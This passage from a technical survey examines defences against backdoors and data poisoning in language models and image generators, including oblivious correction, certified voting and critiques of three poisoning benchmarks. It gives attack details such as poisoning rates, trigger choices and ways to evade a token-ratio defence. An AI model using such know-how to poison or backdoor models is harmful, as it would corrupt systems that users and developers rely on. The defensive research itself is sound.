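A defender may be able to remove a backdoor they cannot detect. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

Their method comes from a trick for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo $n$ (so that results wrap around at $n$), but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find $x + y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and computes

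$$P\big(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\big).$$

The two uses of $u$ cancel. The calculation makes three calls to $P$, so it goes wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating it with new values of $u$ and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, and the user never has to find out which inputs are faulty.

To do the same for a trained model, the defender must know something about how the correct answers depend on the input. One theorem assumes that they are close to a linear function of $n$ input numbers and that inputs are spread uniformly over a bounded convex region. To check the answer at a suspicious input, the defender picks two random points on a line through it, queries the model at both and extrapolates from those two answers to the suspicious input. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the results. If the model is within $\delta/(20n)$ of the correct answer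 on nearly all inputs, the median is almost certainly within $\delta$ of a clean answer, whatever the model outputs at the suspicious input. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 1$, the model would have to be accurate to within 0.00005 on nearly all inputs. A version for polynomials magnifies errors even more.

Under another theorem, the defender can produce a whole clean model if the inputs are uniformly random bit strings and the correct answers are close to a function made up of a few strong patterns, such as a shallow decision tree. In all these theorems, the attacker can do anything to the model as long as the model stays accurate on average, which the defender can check with fresh samples. The attacker cannot change the correct answers or the distribution of inputs.

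Language models do not meet these conditions, because nobody has a simple formula for good answers to prompts. The method from Goldwasser and colleagues works because each question it sends to the model is random on its own. Rewriting a user's prompt, as PEPPER does for image generators, is superficially similar but gives much less protection. The rewritten prompts stay close to the original in meaning or appearance, and Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers to everything near a chosen input.

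### When learning helps to catch a trigger

A defender could also try to detect the trigger when someone uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this as a game. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from some class $\mathcal{F}$. The trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker replaces the original function with another from $\mathcal{F}$ that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must determine which pair it received.

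With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of being right is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\text{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon)\right).$$

Here $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The VC dimension, $\text{VC}(\mathcal{F})$, measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of yes and no labels.

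The defender collects the suspect function's answers on random inputs, uses them to learn what the answer to a new input should be, and compares that with the function's actual answer. Rare backdoors are easiest to catch this way, because a random sample will probably miss the corrupted answers. A more flexible class of functions takes a larger sample to learn, and a larger sample is more likely to include corrupted answers. If the VC dimension, which measures this flexibility, were a billion, the defence would be reliable only against a backdoor that affected far fewer than one input in a billion.

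The result depends on the trigger being chosen at random, whereas real attackers usually choose their own. Christiano and colleagues explain that inserting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy if the attacker could choose the trigger.

Defence is harder when computing power is limited. Any class of functions that can be learned efficiently is also efficiently defendable, but under certain cryptographic assumptions the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not. The proof uses obfuscation, which scrambles a program to hide how it works, and assumes an attacker who writes the backdoored function directly. Kaneko argues that obfuscation does not protect a poisoner, because a poisoner can influence the function only through data.

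### Certified defence by voting

A certified defence assumes a limit on the number of poisoned samples instead of a particular trigger, target behaviour or form of poison. Khaddaj and colleagues describe Levine and Feizi's version for classifiers, in which the developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote.

The guarantee comes from counting. If a sample's own content determines which part it goes into, adding a sample affects only one model. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. With $r$ added samples, the lead shrinks by at most $2r$, so the answer cannot change if

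$$\text{votes}_{\text{first}} - \text{votes}_{\text{second}} > 2r.$$

Certifying an answer against 250 poisoned documents, the number that worked in Souly and colleagues' experiments, requires a lead of more than 500 votes. That takes at least 501 separately trained models, and more if they disagree. The table applies this requirement to Souly and colleagues' largest corpus, which has 260 billion tokens, and sizes each model by the same rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

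| Share of votes for first and second answer | Models needed | Tokens per model | Parameters per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 501 | 519 million | 26 million |
| 80% and 20% | 834 | 312 million | 16 million |
| 60% and 30% | 1,667 | 156 million | 8 million |
| 40% and 30% | 5,001 | 52 million | 2.6 million |

The obstacle is the quality of the small models, not computing power. A model with 26 million parameters is far less capable than one 500 times its size, and combining 501 small models by vote cannot add knowledge that none of them contains. Training all 501 takes much less computing power than training one model with 13 billion parameters, but training 501 full-sized models would require about 500 times as much data.

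Splitting only the fine-tuning data avoids part of this loss, because all the models can start from the same pretrained model. But the certificate then doesn't cover poison in the pretraining data. Splitting a fine-tuning set of 10,000 samples among 501 models would also leave each model with only about 20.

Voting can extend to generated text if the models vote on each token and always use the winner. If every vote in an answer has a lead of more than $2r$, the poison cannot change the answer. The first token stays the same, so the models vote on the second from the same text, and so on. But leads will often be small, because many words can continue a sentence equally well. The last row of the table shows how serious this problem becomes.

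Image generators are even harder to defend, because they predict numbers instead of choosing between options. Taking the median of many models' predictions would limit how far a few poisoned models could move each number, but the numbers could still shift, and any shift would carry over into the next denoising step.

A certificate also limits what a model can learn, and better engineering cannot remove that limit. A guarantee that no 250 added documents can change an answer covers honest documents too, so the model could not learn a correction or a new discovery from so few sources wherever the certificate applied. Khaddaj and colleagues similarly argue that many features that matter for a classifier's accuracy appear in only a few samples, so Levine and Feizi's method can stay competitive only when certifying against a small number of poisoned samples.

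The calculation is also very pessimistic, because it treats a model as compromised if it receives a single poisoned document. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 documents were not enough to implant the backdoor. If a developer secretly and randomly divided a corpus among five models, each would receive about 50 of 250 poisoned documents, probably too few to affect any of them. An attacker would need roughly 1,250 documents to reach 250 per model. This estimate is based on one kind of backdoor and is not a certificate, but it suggests that using a small number of models could noticeably increase the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs.

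### Which assumption to make

It is reasonable to assume a limit on the number of poisoned documents when an attacker has to place each one by hand, but not when the attacker is a large publishing operation such as the Pravda network. A developer could put everything from one publisher into the same part of the data, so that each publisher affects only one model however much it writes. The certificate would then assume a limit on the number of dishonest publishers instead of documents. It would still fail against someone who posts comments on thousands of other people's sites, or who runs many sites while hiding their common ownership.

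A developer who runs the whole training process can safely assume that the attacker controls only data. This assumption rules out the 2022 constructions, but it does not help someone who downloads a finished model. A developer can also safely assume that some trusted data exists if they wrote or checked it, though a small trusted set may not cover the topic the attacker chose.

The most promising approach seems to be that of Khaddaj and colleagues, who base their assumption on something the attack needs in order to work, so an attacker who violates it also weakens the attack. But their version takes too much compute to test on a large language model, and Granziol's result shows that an effective attack need not leave the trace a defender is looking for. It is still unclear which assumption about attackers is weak enough to hold for an attack nobody has seen, yet strong enough to support a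 defence that leaves the model useful.

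## Judging whether benchmark results hold in a deployed pipeline

A developer choosing a defence can rarely test each one on a full training run, and so has to rely on published tests. Three benchmarks cover language models, preference data and image generators. Each uses fixed models, attacks and scoring, which makes its results easier to compare than those of separate papers. However, these conditions are often very different from those in which a developer would use the defence.

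### Three benchmarks

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 200 experiments with eight attacks on six language models. Five of the attacks poison fine-tuning data. The paper also tests seven defences against data poisoning. One defence, which uses GPT-4 to recognise prompts containing a trigger, performed poorly. The table gives average attack success rates against the other six defences on Llama-2-7B-Chat. In one test the backdoor makes the model refuse ordinary requests with a fixed sentence, and in the other it makes the model comply with harmful requests.

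| Defence | Fixed refusal | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 clean samples | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Storing the weights at lower precision | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Pruning | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| Changing the randomness of the output | 18.0% | 83.6% |
| CROW | 4.7% | 85.6% |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42.2% |

The undefended success rate of 84.2% for harmful requests in the table above comes from the paper's attack results for that task. The paper's defence table gives 96.1%, but the column containing that figure exactly repeats the results for a different task, sentiment classification. Against the incorrect 96.1% baseline, every defence seems to lower the success rate by at least ten percentage points, but against 84.2% only CleanGen has a clear effect.

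Some attack figures are also less alarming than they look. Poisoned versions of Mistral-7B complied with 88.9% of harmful requests containing the trigger, but the original model already complied with 83.2%.

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) poisoned 3% or 5% of the preference data for 22 models with up to 32 billion parameters. In one attack, a trigger makes the model mention a company, politician or political topic. The increase in the share of answers with the mention, averaged over four such targets, ranged from 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 in Qwen-1.5-14B. They also compared five preference-training algorithms on Llama-2-7B under an attack that makes answers worse. The most resistant algorithm reduced the average damage from 30.0 to 22.7 on their scale, while one designed to cope with wrongly labelled preferences reduced it only to 28.6.

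*BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared nine attacks and four defences on image generators, using Stable Diffusion v1.5 and a small generator of 32-by-32-pixel pictures. On the small generator, one defence, TERD, perfectly separated triggered inputs from clean ones for three attacks. On Stable Diffusion, two other defences had only a limited effect on an attack that makes the model produce a fixed picture, and they raised FID by 36 and 110 points from 28.8.

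The measured success rate varied considerably with the judge. For EvilEdit, an attack meant here to replace dogs with cats, GPT-4o counted 61.1% of pictures as successes, while a standard image classifier counted 37.1%. GPT-4o also checked whether the pictures kept the prompt's other details. The Rickrolling attack produced a cat 96.8% of the time but kept only 5.5% of those details, so users would probably notice that something was wrong.

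Recent work still draws on these benchmarks. *BackdoorLLM* appears in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which closes a US government research programme on backdoors. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026) adapts the training pipeline of *PoisonBench* to study data that a developer might adopt because it improves a benchmark score.

### What a review of 183 papers found

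In November 2025, Abad and colleagues published a review of how researchers evaluated backdoor defences in 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading conferences. Researchers tested more than 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of very small images, and about 20% on the larger ImageNet. Only about 5% of the papers reported a running time, and nine measured how well the attack was hidden. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker, although Abad and colleagues claim in their introduction that researchers almost never do. Defences that act before training, such as data filters, and hybrid methods together made up less than 5% of the total.

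The reviewers then ran 15 of the defences in more than 3,000 experiments with five attacks, four model architectures and three datasets. Defences that worked on MNIST often failed on ImageNet. Meta-Sift, which tries to select a clean subset of the training data, was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet. It cut attack success there to 1% or less and kept accuracy between about 66% and 80%, but its average accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, was about 12%.

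A low attack success rate sometimes meant that the defence had made the model useless. On CIFAR-100, a defence called AIBD reduced attack success to zero at the lowest poisoning rate, but the model's accuracy was 3.5%. Accuracy was just as low when the training data contained no poison.

All these experiments used image classifiers, so their accuracy figures cannot be used to estimate how well a defence would work on a language model. Most of the 183 papers also concern images, though more have covered text since 2022. Results probably vary between datasets for generative models too, since the same image-generator detectors scored very differently in separate papers.

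### Where tests differ from practice

**Poisoning rate.** Tests usually use far more poison than a web publisher could place. In Li and colleagues' test on harmful requests, 400 of the 800 training samples were poisoned, and the fixed-picture attacks in *BackdoorDM* used between 10% and 100%. A high rate makes the attack look stronger. For Llama-3-8B and the company Tesla, Fu and colleagues fitted the share of answers with the planted mention, $f$, to the poisoned share of the data, $r$:

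$$\ln f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

The formula gives about 4.5% of answers at the 3% poisoning rate they used, but 0.07% at a rate of 0.1%, compared with 0.06% without poison. This does not support their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially. However, they varied the poisoned share within one dataset, so the result does not separate the effect of the percentage of poison from that of the number of poisoned samples.

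A higher poisoning rate can make a defence appear either more or less effective. In Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, raising the rate from 0.5% to 20% increased attack success after Meta-Sift from 8% to 68%. The same increase reduced attack success after PDB, which plants a defensive backdoor during training, from 34% to 21%. A defence that withstands heavy poisoning may therefore still fail at a low poisoning rate.

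**Model size.** Results from small models can overstate or understate the vulnerability of larger ones. In the *PoisonBench* test with planted mentions, the average effect in the Qwen-2.5 family rose from 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion, then fell to 54 at 32 billion. In the Yi family, the effect was slightly smaller in the larger model. Li and colleagues found that larger models were less vulnerable to edits to their weights but more vulnerable to planted reasoning steps. The choice of trigger can matter more than size. On Llama-3-8B, the Tesla attack scored 5.6 points when the trigger was an ordinary question and 96.6 when it was an out-of-place word.

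Deployed models often go through several training stages, but benchmarks usually measure the model straight after the poisoned one. This overstates the threat from attacks that later training would overwrite, such as many backdoors for harmful requests. It can also overstate how well a scanner would work on the deployed model, since Souly and colleagues found that later clean training can make a backdoor's trigger more exact.

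Whether a result holds in deployment also depends on what the researchers measured. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, 10% of the preference pairs taught models to express hostility to AI when a prompt touched on AI. The models learned to assign the poisoned answers a higher probability than the alternatives, but this only partly affected the answers they wrote for new prompts. Graf and colleagues measured planted preferences by comparing probabilities, so their figures may also overstate what users would see.

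A benchmark favours the defence when it gives the defender clean data or a clean model. The *BackdoorLLM* comparison used 100 trusted samples for fine-tuning, which most companies could write themselves. A trusted model is harder to obtain. CleanGen compares each token's probability under the suspect model with its probability under a second model, and uses the second model's token when the ratio is too high. A small company may have a suitable second model from another supplier. A developer training the most capable model available has no equally capable clean one, and substituting tokens from a weaker model could lower the quality of the answers.

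**Thresholds tuned on known attacks.** Tuning settings on known attacks also favours the defence. When Li and colleagues tested changing the temperature, which controls how random the output is, they searched for the best value and chose 0.5 for harmful requests but 3.0 for fixed refusals. A defender who does not know the target behaviour cannot choose between them. A temperature of 3.0 would also make most answers close to incoherent. The reported perplexity does not reflect this. It is identical to the undefended figure in all ten tests, probably because the team calculated it from the unchanged weights and not from the generated text.

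Abad and colleagues did the opposite and kept every defence at its default settings, which they acknowledge may have understated what some could do. To measure how much a defence $d$ varied between datasets $D_i$, they averaged the distance of each attack success rate from the mean for the same experiment $e$:

$$\text{MADS}_d = \frac{1}{E\,|D|}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\left|\text{ASR}_{d,e}^{D_i} - \mu_{d,e}\right|$$

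Here $E$ is the number of experiments, $|D|$ is the number of datasets and $\mu_{d,e}$ is the mean. A low score should indicate that a defence needs little retuning, but the score is useful only alongside accuracy. Three defences scored close to zero, yet two of them left almost no accuracy on ImageNet and the third, PDB, failed there completely.

Comparisons that leave out computing time and memory favour defences that need a lot of either. Three of the defences in the review's experiments did not finish within ten hours in some settings, and some runs needed more than 300 gigabytes of memory. The reviewers left failed runs blank, so a defence's average covers only the settings in which it finished. Computing demands may be higher still for pretraining, since a corpus can have hundreds of millions of documents, while ImageNet has just over a million pictures.

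A published test usually examines one fixed model, whereas a deployed model may change every few weeks. Each update can introduce new poison, and each scan can raise a false alarm. If a scanner wrongly flags 2% of clean models and its errors are independent, a developer who scans 52 clean updates in a year has a 65% chance of at least one false alarm. Results can also vary without an update. When Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, attack success fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences. A single good result therefore tends to overstate how reliable a defence would be over a year.

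### Whether benchmarks exaggerate the danger

He et al. argue that research on poisoning assumes access that attackers seldom have. They surveyed published attacks and found that most simply assume the attacker can add or change training data. In practice, they say, companies keep their instruction and preference data private, and fine-tuning sets for a particular task are often small enough for the people who collect them to check. Even after a successful attack, examples of good answers in the prompt can weaken the effect. He et al. want researchers to show how poison would get into the data and last through the later stages.

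BiBadDiff, one of the attacks on Stable Diffusion in the *BackdoorDM* benchmark, changes only the training data. It succeeded 34% of the time, and the poisoned model got only 19% of the details right even on clean prompts. An attack with the same kind of target that also changed the training objective succeeded 99.6% of the time.

Their objection is weaker for web data, where Carlini and colleagues had already shown that attackers can use expired domains to insert poisoned data, and Graf and colleagues later examined planted comments. A dataset supplier also doesn't need to break into anything if developers want the data. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, models trained on poisoned preference data still improved on an ordinary test of helpfulness and harmlessness, so a developer who looked only at the score would have had reason to keep the data.

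He and colleagues are right that a high attack success rate in a benchmark is not an estimate of the risk to a deployed model. A benchmark that gives the attacker unrealistic power can overstate that risk, but it can also overstate how well a defence works, because heavy poisoning with a conspicuous trigger may be easier to detect than the smaller, better-hidden dose that a real attacker could manage.

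### What developers disclose and officials ask for

Outsiders usually cannot tell which test conditions resemble a commercial pipeline. According to He et al., large developers typically do not release their pretraining or post-training data, even when they release the weights, as Meta does with Llama. Meta has said that it cleans web data for Llama 3 by removing unsafe content, extracting the useful text, and judging quality with both fixed rules and trained models. This helps, but outsiders cannot tell from a list of filters how much poison they catch.

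Official texts recommend or require precautions but do not set a level of performance for defenses. NIST's taxonomy of attacks and mitigations is voluntary. The 2025 guidance on AI data security from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners recommends recording where data came from and protecting it with hashes and digital signatures, but hashes and signatures do not reveal poison that was already in the original data. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, whose duties do not yet apply, requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures against data poisoning "where appropriate". It sets no minimum recall or maximum attack success rate. The European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks, but these could repeat the weaknesses of existing ones.

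### Questions for a reported result

CleanGen's 0.1% is the best defence result in the *BackdoorLLM* comparison, and six questions show how far a developer could rely on it.

1. What does an unpoisoned model do in the same test? The original Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 26% of harmful requests containing a trigger. A perfect defence might therefore score about 26%, and CleanGen's 42% is closer to success than it first appears.
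2. Who could have planted this much poison? Half of the training samples were poisoned in the test on harmful requests. A dataset supplier could arrange that, but a web publisher could not.
3. What help did the defender have? CleanGen needs a second model without the same backdoor. Two models trained on the same poisoned web pages might share it.
4. Who chose the settings, and when? Li and colleagues used the values that CleanGen's designers recommended, including a threshold of 20 for the ratio of probabilities. This is better than choosing a value after seeing the results.
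5. What happens to harmless prompts? Perplexity hardly changed, but the comparison doesn't report how often CleanGen replaced a harmless token or how much time the second model added.
6. Has anyone attacked this defence in particular? The comparison used five existing attacks. An attacker who knew the threshold might spread the target behaviour over many tokens, each only moderately more probable than normal.

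The result is good evidence that CleanGen can suppress a fixed sentence in a small model when a trusted second model is available. It is much weaker evidence that CleanGen can suppress open-ended behaviour, and it does not cover a model that the developer keeps updating.

A developer could answer similar questions about its own pipeline through an outside test. An auditor would write harmless documents that link invented phrases to an invented fact, and deposit a hash of the list with a third party. The developer would add the documents to a copy of its raw data and run its normal pipeline on that copy. The auditor could then count how many documents survived and test whether a model trained on the result had learned the link. The developer would not have to publish its filters, but knowing the survival rate would help an attacker. If 5% of planted documents survive, an attacker who needs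 250 in the training set knows to place about 5,000 in the raw data.

Reporting only a broad range, or waiting to publish the figure until the pipeline has changed, would make it less useful to both attackers and customers. The test would also cover only the kinds of poison the auditor thought to write. It is still an open question what a developer could publish that outsiders could check but that wouldn't help attackers.
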